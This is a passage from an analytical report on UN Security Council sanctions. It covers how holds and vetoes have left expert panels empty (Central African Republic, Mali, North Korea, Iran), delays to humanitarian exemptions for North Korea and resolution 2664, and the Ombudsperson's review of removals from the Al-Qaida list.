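A hold on one name can leave a panel without its specialist in a field such as finance or weapons. A hold on the whole slate leaves the panel with no experts, even though it still formally exists and its reporting deadlines still apply. The United States disabled the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body in a similar way, by blocking new judges.

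### The Central African Republic panel, 2025 to 2026

The Council unanimously renewed the CAR sanctions and the panel on 29 July 2025. Russia voted for the renewal and then placed its hold on the panel's members, according to Security Council Report. In December the chair of the 2745 Committee, which administers these sanctions, told the Council that the late appointment of chairs and "the current hold on the nomination of the Panel of Experts" had disrupted the committee's schedule, according to the United Nations summary.

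The UN appointed three experts in February 2026, after Russia lifted the hold. If the 2745 Committee has the usual six-month limit on holds, Russia delayed the appointments for about as long as it could without asking for an extension or openly rejecting the candidates. The midterm report was due on 31 January, before the experts were appointed, so Russia didn't need to reject them.

Two of the experts began work on 2 March and the third on 6 April. The panel's yearly mandate runs to the end of August, so half of it had passed before anyone started. The final report was due on 15 June, which left them about three months for work that the Council had expected to take more than nine. They visited the country in March and April and finished in time for the committee to discuss the report on 5 June.

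The CAR held presidential, legislative and local elections in December 2025, when the panel had no members. The final report still covers some of that period. It credits new peace agreements with helping the elections take place, and records about 1,300 disarmed fighters and 1,025 collected firearms. Experts can get such figures later from the people running the disarmament programme. Smuggled weapons and abuses by armed men are harder to reconstruct, because nobody keeps a register of them and witnesses move away. Nobody can list what the panel would have found that winter, so this kind of blocking is hard to criticise in detail.

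Russia does not seem to have explained the 2025 hold in public, though it may have given the committee a reason. Russia had an obvious interest in the panel's work. The Wagner Group's operations in the CAR were its most elaborate in Africa, according to ORF, an Indian research institute. By late July 2026 the panel also still lacked an expert on natural resources. That gap would suit Russia, because companies linked to Wagner have mined gold in the CAR, but no one has reported that Russia caused it. The UN was short of money and may just have been slow to recruit.

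### Earlier holds and the reasons given

Russia had done this before on a larger scale: in September 2021 it was holding up appointments to the panels on South Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the CAR and Mali. Diplomats told the Associated Press (2021) that Russia considered the proposed panels geographically unbalanced and some of the candidates biased. It objected to the number of Western experts and wanted more Russians, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Flouting U.N. sanctions in Africa?* (2021). The mandates of three of the panels had expired during the summer, and their investigations had stalled. RFE/RL noted that a UN body monitoring the CAR had that year condemned "grave human rights abuses" attributed to Wagner.

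The complaint about geography was reasonable, because a panel drawn mostly from Western countries may overlook things and is easier for governments elsewhere to dismiss. The Secretariat could also address it by proposing different people. But Russia could have pressed for a better mix while letting the unobjectionable candidates start. Holding up four panels at once gave Russia more bargaining power but set back investigations in four countries at war.

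In August 2023 Russia placed another hold on the CAR panel, saying the panel lacked independence and was biased against Russia. ORF, citing the panel's report, describes it as a six-month hold, though Russia lifted it in December. The new experts then had until July 2024 to finish their work. This complaint was harder to satisfy than the one about geography, because if a government counts criticism of its conduct as bias, replacing the experts helps only if the new ones find less to criticise.

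A panel can be biased. Russia's complaints about the North Korea panel's reliance on American intelligence had some substance, and an expert who has publicly taken sides in a conflict should not investigate it. A hold is a sensible way to block such an appointment, but a poor way to deal with bias in a whole panel, because it prevents the experts from producing the evidence that others would need to judge them.

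### Committees without chairs

The chair who complained about the hold in December 2025 had also started late, because the UN Security Council did not name its committee chairs for 2025 until 29 May. Several of the five members that had joined in January wanted the same committees.

The Council had prepared for a short delay. Under a rule it adopted in 2023, its president takes over the chairs' duties in January if members have not agreed on the chairs by then. The Council first used the rule in 2025, and when January ended without agreement, later presidents informally kept performing those duties.

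The CAR committee received the previous panel's midterm report on 26 December 2024 but did not consider it until 11 June 2025, according to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 13 June 2025 from the Panel of Experts* (2025). That was 13 days after the Council named the chairs. The committee discussed the panel's final report in the same month, so its members had no chance to respond to the midterm findings while the experts were still investigating.

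The delay also affected the Council's working group on children and armed conflict, which negotiates conclusions on abuses against children. Security Council Report found that the group completed conclusions on only one country in 2025. Seven reports from that year were still pending in July 2026.

The 2026 deadlock over the Iran committee has been harder to settle because the governments disagree about whether the committee exists. Colombia proposed handling its chair separately from the other posts. Members would agree informally on a chair for the Iran committee, which would then meet to appoint that person under a 1998 procedure, and the Council would announce the other chairs in a separate note. The United States, Britain and France had opposed any separation but accepted this plan. Russia and China were uncomfortable with it because it required the Iran committee to meet.

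Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, told Massoud that Russia, with implicit Chinese support, was retaliating for the return of the Iran sanctions. The elected and incoming members did not name anyone in their protest of 19 August. The Latvian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Press Stakeout on Subsidiary Bodies* (2026) lists Kyrgyzstan, a military ally of Russia, among the signatories, so the frustration was not limited to Western countries.

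Experts can be appointed while a committee has no chair, as the CAR experts were in February 2026. But between January 2025 and the August 2026 protest, the CAR committee had both a chair and a working panel only from 29 May to the end of August 2025, about three months out of more than 19.

### Ending a panel by veto

Russia has also ended panels openly, by vetoing their renewal in the Council.

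| Panel | Date | Vote | What ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | 30 August 2023 | 13 for; Russia against; China abstained | The panel and the sanctions |
| North Korea | 28 March 2024 | 13 for; Russia against; China abstained | The panel |
| Iran | 17 September 2026 | 11 for; Russia and China against; Pakistan and Somalia abstained | The panel, which had no members |

The Mali sanctions had an end date, so they lapsed when the Council failed to renew them. Mali's military government had asked for the sanctions to end. Nebenzia, the Russian ambassador, supported the request and accused the panel of serving foreign influence over Mali. That month the panel had reported that Malian troops and their "foreign security partners", presumably Wagner, were using violence against women to spread terror.

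On the same day, Russia proposed an alternative draft that would have extended the Mali sanctions for one last year but ended the panel immediately. Only Russia voted for it, Japan voted against, and the other 13 members abstained.

Nebenzia argued that the sanctions on North Korea no longer reflected reality and that the Council should put a time limit on them. He said the panel had been reduced to recycling biased Western information and poor images. The panel was then investigating reports that North Korea was supplying weapons to Russia for its war in Ukraine, which gave Russia a more immediate reason to want the panel shut down. In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up their own team outside the UN to monitor the sanctions.

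### What a hold costs compared with a veto

A member casts a veto in a public vote, usually explains it, and hears the other members' replies. Since 2022, the General Assembly has also had a standing rule to debate each veto, normally within ten working days. Members place holds in closed committees, and outsiders learn of them from diplomats, a panel's report or a line in a chair's briefing.

The CAR panel's next renewal suggests that a hold can have few consequences for the state that places it. On 29 July 2026 the Council met for 12 minutes and extended the panel by 15 votes to none. France, China and the CAR speak in the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Peace and security in Africa* (2026), but nobody mentions that the panel had spent half its previous mandate without members. Russia did not speak. The CAR's representative asked the experts to look more deeply into who arms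 and finances the rebels, work the panel could hardly have done while the hold left it without members.

Russia could have expressed its doubts about the panel through its vote. In February 2025 it and China abstained when the Council renewed the Sudan panel by 13 votes to none, according to Radio Tamazuj's *UN Security Council renews Sudan sanctions panel for one year* (2025). In August 2026 Nebenzia said that some countries used sanctions, including those on the CAR, as a "favourite instrument of foreign policy pressure". Yet Russia voted for the CAR sanctions in 2025 and 2026.

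One likely reason Russia used a hold instead of a veto is that a veto would have ended the sanctions along with the panel. The CAR sanctions now target armed groups that the government, which is friendly to Russia, is fighting, and the government agreed to the renewal in 2026. Russia therefore had reason to keep the sanctions, but it also had reason to dislike the investigators. When it openly proposed keeping the sanctions on Mali without the investigators, the proposal got one vote. The hold on the CAR panel achieved much the same result for six months without a vote.

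Russia and China used both methods against the Iran panel. The return of the old sanctions in September 2025 restored the panel. The Secretary-General proposed members, but the committee never approved them, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The panel had no experts during its first year, so it had done no monitoring when the veto ended it in September 2026.

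Russia and China had nonetheless urged the United States not to hold the vote, and Nebenzia complained that Washington had chosen "confrontation". Since the panel already had no members, the vote mainly made the obstruction more widely visible. At the meeting, the American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, accused Russia and China of hiding their own dealings with Iran, and said that appointments to the Yemen and CAR panels had also been delayed or refused.

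The veto also ended the wait for the panel to be appointed. Anadolu reported that the United States then said it would stop trying to set up the panel through the committee and would work on getting a chair and updating the sanctions list. While a panel exists on paper, its supporters have reason to keep negotiating over names instead of organising a substitute like the one set up for North Korea after the veto.

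The embarrassment of a public vote has not deterred Russia when it wanted to end a panel altogether. But a hold is less embarrassing, and a member can repeat it each time the appointments come up. The CAR panel's current mandate runs to 31 August 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). Members had generally preferred a renewal without substantive changes, but they could have kept the outgoing experts in post until the committee agreed on successors, so that a hold would no longer leave the panel empty.

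## Humanitarian exemptions for North Korea and Resolution 2664

The United States has used holds in the 1718 Committee to delay aid to North Korea. In 2018, while Russia was holding up the American request on the oil cap, the United States was holding up applications to send tractors, plumbing parts and water equipment. Aid groups needed the committee's permission to send these goods, so any of its 15 members could delay the shipments. In December 2022 the Council adopted resolution 2664, which replaced case-by-case permission with a standing humanitarian exemption from asset freezes. The exemption does not cover restrictions on importing goods, and in 2025 the United States held up aid projects again.

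### Why a water pump needs permission

Resolution 2397, which set the petroleum cap, also bans supplying North Korea with industrial machinery, vehicles, and iron, steel and other metals. Paragraph 7 defines these by customs codes broad enough to cover pumps, water filters, pipes and drilling equipment. 38 North's *The Human Costs of UN Sanctions and Funding Shortfalls for Humanitarian Aid* (2019) counts 59 prohibited categories, including syringes, needles and wheelchairs. In its report on North Korea, the UN Panel of Experts (2019) pointed out that paragraph 7 exempts spare parts for civilian passenger aircraft but not aid.

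The Council had some reason to make the ban broad. In the same report, the panel describes a truck factory where, according to one government, North Korea assembled an intercontinental missile. A government trying to slow the missile programme would want to know who would use an imported vehicle or machine tool, but it is much harder to see why it would need to know who would use a wheelchair.

Paragraph 25 lets the committee exempt any activity, case by case, if it decides the exemption is necessary for the work of aid groups or serves another purpose consistent with the resolutions. The committee makes this decision by consensus too.

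The 1718 Committee's *Implementation Assistance Notice No. 7*, issued on 6 August 2018 and last updated in June 2023, explains how to apply for an exemption. The current text lists ten things an application should contain. The applicant should describe the aid, the recipients and how it chose them, and explain why it needs an exemption. It should specify the goods and quantities, if possible down to the make, model and manufacturer. It should also give the shipping dates, the route and ports, every party involved (including North Korean bodies) and the financial transactions. It should attach an itemised list with values and explain how it will prevent the goods from being diverted.

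Aid groups found it hard to supply these details in advance. They could not place orders without the committee's approval, so they had to find suppliers willing to bid for a contract that might never go ahead. If they later changed the supplier, the route or the quantity, the exemption could become invalid. In May 2018 one UN agency set out to buy 20 refrigerators at $2,400 each for its health programme. By the time the exemption arrived in October, the price had risen to $2,994 each, and the agency could afford only 16.

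### The delays of 2018

According to the panel, the committee received 25 humanitarian applications between January 2018 and January 2019. It approved 16, seven were still pending, and applicants withdrew two. The 1718 Committee's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1718 (2006)* (2018) records 15 approvals under paragraph 25 in 2018 alone, and NK News reported four more on 18 January 2019. Together these make 19 approvals, three more than the panel's total. The committee's count may include projects that were not aid, since paragraph 25 also allows those.

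The panel gives dates for some applications, which show where the time went.

| Goods | Applicant | Days with a national government | Days with the committee | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk-processing equipment | NGO | 53 | 42 | 24 July 2018 |
| Refrigerators | UN agency | None recorded | 49 | 19 October 2018 |
| Parts for four water systems | UN agency | None recorded | 140 | 18 January 2019 |
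| Ambulances and vehicle parts | UN agency | None recorded | 140 | 18 January 2019 |
| Veterinary kits | NGO | 87 | 14 | 29 January 2019 |
| Wheelchairs, crutches and hearing aids | NGO | 83 | 27 | 30 January 2019 |

In the three NGO cases, national governments took 223 of the 306 days, before the committee received the applications. At least one NGO fared worse. It gave a government its application for drilling-rig parts and a sludge pump on 17 May 2018, and the government still had it when the panel wrote its report. The panel does not name these governments or explain why they were slow. Consensus in the committee was therefore only part of the problem for NGOs, though it seems to have been most of the problem for the UN agencies. The water systems that waited 140 days were meant to serve 61,284 people.

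The United States caused at least some of the delay inside the committee. AFP's *US delays UN approval of aid for North Korea* (2018), based on documents AFP saw that November, reports that the United States was delaying several applications. Ireland had applied in August for four relief projects run by Concern Worldwide, its largest aid agency, and the United States had asked for more time. An Italian company was waiting to send tractors under a European Union food programme, and the Red Cross had been waiting since June for a decision on a water project.

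Russia raised the delays in a closed Council meeting on 8 November. Haley, the American ambassador, replied that the United States was "going to take our time" to make sure the goods reached people in need and not the regime. She accused Russia of trying to score "brownie points" with North Korea.

It was reasonable to worry that tractors would be diverted, since an army can use them. But applicants already had to describe how they would monitor their deliveries, and Haley is not reported to have named a group that had lost goods to the regime. The United States was also pursuing a policy of maximum pressure on North Korea at the time. On 18 January 2019, the day the committee granted the four exemptions, the White House announced that Trump would hold a second summit with Kim Jong Un. The risk of diversion had presumably not fallen that week, so the timing suggests that diversion was only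 part of the explanation. It doesn't prove that the United States was using aid as a bargaining chip, since months of complaints from aid groups may also have influenced the decision.

The committee then became much faster. According to 38 North, approvals took an average of 99 days in 2018 and 15 days in the first part of 2019. The second figure presumably leaves out applications filed the year before, such as those that had waited 140 days. NK News, citing the committee's annual report, said the committee approved 38 exemptions in 2019, more than twice as many as in 2018.

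The 38 North study also estimated that unfinished UN aid programmes led to about 4,000 deaths in 2018, 535 of them because of slow exemptions and the rest because of lack of money. The UN had asked donors for $111 million for North Korea that year and received $27.2 million. The estimate for delays is rough, because it assumes that every programme ran at half capacity while it waited for approval. The study calls its total a minimum because it left out many programmes, but the half-capacity assumption could also make the figure too high. Delay and lack of money also overlapped as causes, since the panel noted that a grant could expire while an agency waited for the committee.

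### What the committee changed in the procedure

In its March 2019 report, the panel recommended that the committee set time limits on its discussion of applications. It also proposed a "whitelist" of harmless goods that aid groups could import without applying, and asked for more flexibility about suppliers and technical details.

The committee mostly acted on the request for flexibility. In November 2020 it adopted an American proposal that Kelly Craft, Haley's successor, said would make exemptions "easier and faster", as quoted in NK Pro's *Document*. Under the 1718 Committee's revised notice, an exemption lasts nine months. UN agencies, Red Cross bodies, the International Olympic Committee and groups that have received two exemptions in the previous 18 months can apply directly rather than through a government, as can anyone responding to an epidemic or a natural disaster. The committee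 promised to review emergency requests and extensions faster than others.

Letting NGOs apply directly addresses the stage where they had lost most of their time. But neither the 2020 notice nor the 2023 version includes the panel's other two recommendations, a whitelist and a deadline for decisions. The committee only promises to "endeavor" to decide within a reasonable time. Both recommendations would have limited a single member's power, because a whitelist would have removed some goods from the committee's control and a deadline would have shortened holds.

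Nine months is also fairly short. The panel reported that buying goods abroad takes six to eight months, and a group cannot place its orders until it has the exemption. That leaves one to three months to deal with any problems in shipping, customs clearance or payment. A group that runs out of time needs an extension, and one member can delay that too.

### Resolution 2664, clause by clause

Ireland, whose application the United States had held up in 2018, joined the Council in 2021. In late 2022 the two countries jointly led the negotiations on resolution 2664. The Council adopted it on 9 December by 14 votes to none, with 53 states as co-sponsors, according to a legal commentary from Harvard Law School. India abstained, arguing that terrorist groups in its neighbourhood, including some on UN lists, had posed as charities to evade sanctions.

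An asset freeze forbids anyone to make money or other resources available to a listed person or group, which creates problems for aid workers in a town that a listed group controls. Paragraph 1 of Resolution 2664 allows people to provide, process or pay funds, and to supply goods and services, without breaching a UN asset freeze when this is necessary for the timely delivery of humanitarian aid or for "other activities that support basic human needs". The second category is wider than emergency relief. In Yemen, aid groups have used humanitarian carve-outs to repair water and electricity systems.

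The carve-out covers the UN and its agencies, other international organisations, and humanitarian organisations with observer status at the General Assembly, such as the Red Cross. It also covers NGOs if they receive government or international funding and take part in UN response plans, appeals or coordination groups. Their employees, grantees, subsidiaries and implementing partners have the same protection while doing that work. A sanctions committee can add others by consensus, so a small charity outside the UN's plans would still need all 15 members to agree.

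Aid groups that rely on the carve-out must make reasonable efforts to limit what listed people gain from their work. The Emergency Relief Coordinator, the UN's senior aid official, briefs the committees every year on how groups are using it. The Council asked the groups to supply information for these briefings, and asked the Secretary-General to report on the unintended humanitarian harm that sanctions cause. The committees must issue guidance on the carve-out and monitor how it works, including any risk of diversion. By November 2024 only six committees had issued a guidance notice, and the 1267 Committee was not among them (Debarre 2024, *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action from the Unintended Effects of Sanctions*, International Peace Institute).

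Resolution 2664 replaced two narrower exemptions, for Somalia and Haiti, and left an earlier one for Afghanistan in place. Its exemption also applies to any future asset freeze unless the Council decides otherwise. A permanent member that disliked the exemption could still threaten to veto new sanctions unless the Council left it out. But it would have to make that demand openly to the rest of the Council, and if nobody raised the matter, the exemption would protect aid groups.

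The Council put a time limit on the carve-out only for the 1267 list, where it would apply for two years, until 10 December 2024. It did so because some governments feared that ISIL and Al-Qaida would profit from a permanent carve-out. Debarre reported that the limit made aid groups and banks reluctant to change their practices, since the old rules might return. In December 2024, shortly before the carve-out was due to expire, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2761, which removed the limit.

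While the time limit was in place, any permanent member could have ended the exemption for the 1267 list by vetoing its renewal. Now the Council would need a new resolution to end it, which any permanent member could veto.

### What still needs permission in North Korea

The carve-out applies only to the asset freeze. The bans on machinery, vehicles and metals remain, as do the other measures against North Korea. According to the committee's 2023 notice, anything these measures prohibit still requires a case-by-case exemption.

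Suppose a UN agency wants to dig a well for a clinic in North Korea in 2027. It hires a local drilling firm that is on the sanctions list, and buys an electric pump and steel pipe abroad. When the well is finished, the agency will hand the equipment to a government department that is also on the list.

| Step | Sanction involved | Does the agency need the committee's permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Paying the drilling firm | Asset freeze | No, since December 2022 |
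| Using a foreign bank's account with a North Korean bank to send the money | Ban on such accounts | Yes |
| Importing the pump | Machinery ban | Yes |
| Importing the steel pipe | Metals ban | Yes |
| Giving the equipment to the listed department | Asset freeze | No, since December 2022 |

If neither the firm nor the department was on the list, the asset freeze would not have stopped the agency, and resolution 2664 would make no difference to the project. The agency can include the pump and the pipe in one application. If a member places a hold on the application, the agency may pay the firm to drill the hole but will have no pump or pipe to install.

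UN agencies have had trouble getting money into North Korea even with the committee's permission. In 2016 the committee allowed Bank Sputnik, a Russian bank, to keep an account for them with North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank. The UN sent its money there through Commerzbank, a German bank, which stopped handling payments connected with North Korea in September 2017. The panel reported in 2019 that nobody had found a replacement and that aid workers were carrying large amounts of cash into the country. In its 2023 notice the committee still described the need for a banking channel as urgent.

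An exemption also does not replace national licences. An American charity with the committee's approval may still need a US licence, and a supplier or customs office may refuse to handle the goods anyway.

### Banks and the fear of diversion

Outside North Korea, the carve-out seems to have helped, although the evidence comes mostly from aid groups. Debarre reported that banks' investigations of the Norwegian Refugee Council's payments fell by 40 per cent in the months after the Security Council adopted the carve-out. Money-transfer companies in Libya and north-west Syria began serving groups they had turned away. In Yemen, one organisation got blocked payments released by explaining the rule to the bank's head of compliance.

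The improvement did not last everywhere. By November 2023 the Norwegian Refugee Council was reporting that "de-risking", in which banks restrict or refuse services to avoid legal trouble, had risen by 300 per cent. The baseline for that increase is unclear, so it cannot be compared directly with the earlier fall, but banks were plainly still cautious. Many national laws against money laundering and terrorist financing have no humanitarian exemption, and a bank may earn too little from an aid group to justify the paperwork and the risk to its reputation.

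A humanitarian exemption makes a payment lawful but does not oblige a bank to process it, and habits change slowly. One aid organisation told Debarre that the 2010 humanitarian exemption for Somalia had only recently changed how banks and others behaved. If that is typical, the results by 2024 are weak evidence of what resolution 2664 will eventually achieve.

The main objection to the carve-out is that listed groups will take some of the aid. Debarre answers by distinguishing theft and sham charities from incidental benefits, such as a tax or administrative fee that an aid group must pay to work in an area. The resolution does not protect sham charities, and it accepts that some incidental benefits are unavoidable. She found no reported evidence that the carve-out had led to diversion or a significant increase in incidental benefits.

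This is encouraging but not conclusive. The Irish government, which had helped negotiate the resolution, paid for the paper. Aid groups have an interest in keeping the carve-out, and Debarre writes that their culture used to be "don't ask, don't tell". Still, the governments that had feared abuse had two years to produce an example, and no Council member voted against making the carve-out permanent for the 1267 list, where the danger was supposed to be greatest.

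Fears that aid will be diverted are harder to answer in North Korea because the Council has less independent information. Resolution 2664 directs the committee to monitor diversion with help from its panel of experts, but that panel no longer exists. This gives governments that worry about diversion a better excuse for a hold.

### Seventeen projects on hold in 2025

Resolution 2664 had still changed little for North Korea by 2025. That year, the committee went about nine months without approving any of 17 pending aid projects, reportedly because the United States opposed them. All 17 had received exemptions before and needed them extended, according to Asia Business Daily's *UN Grants Sanctions Exemptions for Some Projects on North Korea*. Eight belonged to international organisations such as the World Health Organization and UNICEF, five to South Korean bodies, and four to groups based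 elsewhere, including in the United States. UN agencies are among the first organisations the carve-out protects, but they still needed exemptions for their goods.

The committee had promised to review extensions quickly, but the projects lost nine months, which is about the longest a hold can normally last there. A new exemption would have been valid for the same length of time.

The committee approved all 17 on 5 February 2026, a diplomatic source told Reuters (Kim (2026), in *UN Security Council to exempt sanctions on humanitarian aid for North Korea*). The deadlock over committee chairs did not prevent the approvals.

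Most early accounts of the American hold relied on unnamed officials. In a June interview for RIA Novosti's *МИД приветствовал снятие блока США на ряд проектов по гумсодействию КНДР* (2026), Russia's deputy foreign minister, Alexander Alimov, said on the record that the United States had lifted its hold on the 17 applications in February. He was pleased that "common sense" had prevailed in Washington. Russia likes to draw attention to American obstruction, but his account matches the others.

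As in January 2019, the United States let aid through when it wanted talks. Trump was due to visit China in April 2026, and both Washington and Seoul reportedly hoped to use the trip to restart dialogue with North Korea, according to Dhaka Tribune's *UN to give sanction exemptions on North Korea aid projects* (2026). A South Korean newspaper reported that Trump had personally approved the change. The United States dropped its hold on all 17 projects at once, which is odd if it had been worried about diversion in these particular ones.

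Approvals have since been infrequent. On 18 September 2026 the committee allowed IGNIS Community, an American NGO, to send medical equipment for North Korean children with developmental disabilities. It was the first exemption the committee had confirmed in four months, according to *US nonprofit cleared to send medical equipment for North Korean children* (Reddy, 2026). The gap may be due to a lack of applications rather than another hold.

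A whitelist like the one the panel proposed in 2019 could let in much of this equipment without an application. The committee could adopt one only by consensus, so the United States would have to give up in advance its power to place holds on those goods. The Council could also write the list into a resolution, as it did with the carve-out from asset freezes, but the United States could veto that. The United States helped write resolution 2664, so it is not opposed to standing rules in general. It might accept one for wheelchairs and hand pumps if vehicles and heavy machinery still needed permission.

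## Removing names from the Al-Qaida list without consensus

Resolution 2664 made some payments lawful without any committee's agreement. Since 2011, the 1267 Committee has had a different exception to the consensus rule, for people who want to get off its list. An independent official called the Ombudsperson reviews their requests. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless all 15 members object or one member asks the Security Council to decide.

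### From the Kadi case to the reversed default

In October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the European Union froze his assets as the sanctions required. He could get off the list only if the committee that had put him on it agreed. Kadi sued in the EU's courts, and in September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU's measure as it applied to him, because he had been given no chance to see the evidence against him or challenge it in court.

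The UN Charter obliged European governments to freeze the assets of everyone on the list, but their own courts might now order them to release the money. The Council created the Ombudsperson in December 2009, in resolution 1904. According to Lang's *Non-judicial adjudication in International Law*, which draws on interviews with diplomats who negotiated the resolutions, the Council acted "grudgingly", to save the sanctions, and a court was never a realistic prospect.

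At first the Ombudsperson could collect information and set out the arguments but not recommend an outcome, and removal still needed consensus. In January 2010 Lord Hope of the UK Supreme Court welcomed the new office but wrote that listed people still had no effective judicial remedy. The EU's General Court was not satisfied either, and ruled for Kadi again that September. In June 2011 the Council adopted resolution 1989, which let the Ombudsperson make recommendations and reversed the default for removals.

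The committee removed Kadi from the list in October 2012, after he applied through the Ombudsperson. In its final ruling on his case in July 2013, the European Court of Justice still did not accept the Ombudsperson as a substitute for a court.

### How a name comes off

A listed person can apply to the Ombudsperson for removal without a government's support. The Ombudsperson first asks the relevant states for information, then questions the petitioner, usually in person, and writes a report. The test is whether the listing has a reasonable and credible basis today. The Ombudsperson does not review the original decision, so a removal does not mean that the committee was wrong to list the person.

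The time limits below come mostly from the guidelines of the ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee. The dates are from Yassine Chekkouri's case, as given in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (Malanjum, 2024). Richard Malanjum, a Malaysian judge, became Ombudsperson in February 2022.

| Step | Time allowed | Chekkouri's case |
|---|---|---|
| Ombudsperson sends the petition to the committee | No limit | 23 June 2023 |
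| States supply information | Four months, extendable | Ended 23 December 2023 |
| Ombudsperson questions the petitioner and submits a report | Two months, extendable | 23 April 2024 |
| Ombudsperson presents the report | Within 30 days of its translation | 21 June 2024 |
| Name comes off the list | Ten working days if nobody objects, 60 days if somebody does | 23 August 2024 |
| Petitioner receives formal notice and a redacted report | No limit | 6 September 2024 |

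If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping a name on the list, it stays there. A member can still propose removing it through the ordinary procedure, which requires consensus. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the chair circulates the request for ten working days. A member that objects must give reasons, but its objection only delays the removal until 60 days after the chair circulated the request. The committee can shorten the 60-day period by consensus.

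The same default applies when the state that proposed a listing wants to withdraw it. If several states proposed the listing, they must all agree. The default stops a government that had no part in the original request from keeping the name on the list by objecting alone.

Chekkouri's removal may be an example of the reversed default. The Ombudsperson presented the report on Friday 21 June 2024. If the chair circulated the request the following Monday, the 60 days ended on 23 August, the day his name came off the list. Without an objection, it would have come off in about the second week of July. The timing suggests that at least one government objected but could not keep him on the list. However, the UN has not published the circulation date or said whether anyone objected, so the chair may simply have been slow.

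### Sending a case to the Council

The weak point in this procedure is that any member can ask for a Council decision. The sanctions then stay in force "until the question is decided by the Security Council".

Suppose the Ombudsperson recommends removing a man from the list and, on day 59, a permanent member that wants to keep him there asks the Council to decide. Another member drafts a resolution to remove him, and the permanent member vetoes it. His assets stay frozen because the Council has not decided to remove him. The permanent member can therefore keep him on the list by blocking a decision, without the nine votes it would need to pass a resolution of its own.

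An elected member can make the same request but cannot veto the resolution that follows, so it would need other members' help to keep the name on the list. Formally, then, the 2011 reform took the power to block a removal from the ten elected members and left it with the five permanent ones.

The resolutions give the Council 60 days to decide but don't specify what happens if it doesn't. A lawyer for the petitioner could argue that the sanctions lapse when the period ends. But the phrase "until the question is decided" suggests that they stay in force, and a bank would probably keep the petitioner's account frozen while the lawyers argued.

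Under the Al-Qaida rules, the default is removal while a case is in the committee, but continued sanctions once it reaches the Council. The Iran arrangement of 2016 was better designed in this respect, because a disputed purchase went ahead unless the Council voted to reject it.

No member is publicly known to have used the clause. Before the renewal of June 2024, the UN Office of the Ombudsperson stated on its website that the committee had never overturned a recommendation, and Lang found the same. Embarrassment may be one reason, because a government that asked for a Council vote would have to oppose an independent report in front of the other members, probably by a public veto, to keep one person's assets frozen. It would also risk reviving the court cases that the office was created to end. There may also have been few cases that a permanent member cared about enough to force a vote,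 in which case the clause has never been seriously tested.

### The record

Malanjum reported that by 26 September 2024 the committee had decided 102 requests that went through the whole process, granting 71 and refusing 31. The 71 successful requests removed 66 people, 28 companies or organisations and one alias from the list. The committee removed another name through the office on 9 June 2025, according to the UN notice in Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025).

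The total does not show how the decisions changed over time. The table separates them by period, using the running totals in reports by Malanjum's predecessor, Kipfer Fasciati (2018), and in the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Letter dated 16 December 2021 from the Ombudsperson* (2021).

| Period | Decided | Granted | Refused | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to August 2018 | 74 | 57 | 17 | 77% |
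| August 2018 to December 2021 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 57% |
| December 2021 to September 2024 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 43% |

The last two rows cover few cases, so a few different outcomes would change the percentages substantially. The most likely reason for the fall is that people with strong cases applied early. Many of the first petitioners had been on the list since the months after the September 2001 attacks, when governments added names quickly and on thin evidence. More of the recent requests come from people who have already had a request denied.

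An Ombudsperson who knows that one member can send a case to the Council might avoid recommending a removal that a permanent member would oppose. The experts on the North Korea panel seem to have held back for a similar reason in 2012, when they left a Chinese export out of their report. There is no public evidence that an Ombudsperson has done so, but the reports are confidential, so outsiders could not tell.

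The number of cases has also fallen. The office received no new petitions between late March and late September 2024, although more than 250 people and 80 groups or companies were still on the list a year later, by China's count. Malanjum thought many listed people did not know the office existed, so he published a booklet and gave talks to lawyers in Southeast Asia.

Scholars disagree about whether this is good enough. Kimberly Prost, the first Ombudsperson, defended the office as "realistic and workable" because the Council was not going to accept a court. Ben Emmerson, a UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, wanted a body whose decisions governments would have to accept as final. Gavin Sullivan, a legal scholar, went further and called the office a fig leaf that had helped the sanctions regain their legitimacy. Lang thinks both camps overstate their case, and found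 the office surprisingly effective given how little it resembles a court. The results so far favour Prost, since no petitioner with a favourable recommendation is known to have stayed on the list. But Emmerson objected to the Council's power to overrule the office, and the Council still has that power even though nobody took any of the 71 removals to it.

### Why only one list

People on the other UN sanctions lists cannot apply to the Ombudsperson. This is partly because the courts had mainly threatened the Al-Qaida list, and the Council fixed the procedure for that list. Kadi was on it, as were two of the five men in the British case and the applicant in *Nada v. Switzerland*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2012.

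The permanent members also have less at stake in the Al-Qaida list. None of them is an ally of Al-Qaida, and a listed person is usually a private individual with no government to speak for him, though Masood Azhar was an exception. The North Korea and Libya lists contain officials, state companies and military leaders, and governments use those listings to pressure a state or bargain with it. A permanent member that wants to trade a removal for a concession does not want an independent lawyer to grant the removal first.

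The Council's treatment of the Taliban fits this explanation. In June 2011, on the same day it reversed the default for Al-Qaida, the Council moved the Taliban to a separate list, partly so that it could use removals to encourage peace talks in Afghanistan. People on the new list lost access to the Ombudsperson.

Everyone on the other lists has to petition through the focal point, an office in the UN Secretariat that dates from 2006. For most of that time it did little more than forward petitions to governments and send back the answers. The Council improved it on 19 July 2024 with resolution 2744, which Malta and the United States drafted and all 15 members supported. The focal point can now talk to petitioners and collect information about their cases for the committee, and petitioners are supposed to learn the reasons for the decision.

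Resolution 2744 did not extend the reversed default or give petitioners an independent reviewer whose recommendation takes effect unless the members stop it. The committee still has to agree to a removal, so one member can keep a name on the list however weak the evidence. A person on the Libya list now has a better chance of being heard, but the same 15 governments make the decision under the same rule. Requiring reasons may still do some good, because a government that must explain a refusal may find that it has no reason to give, although China's changing explanations over Azhar suggest that a government can also come up with a new one.

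### What the Ombudsperson lacks

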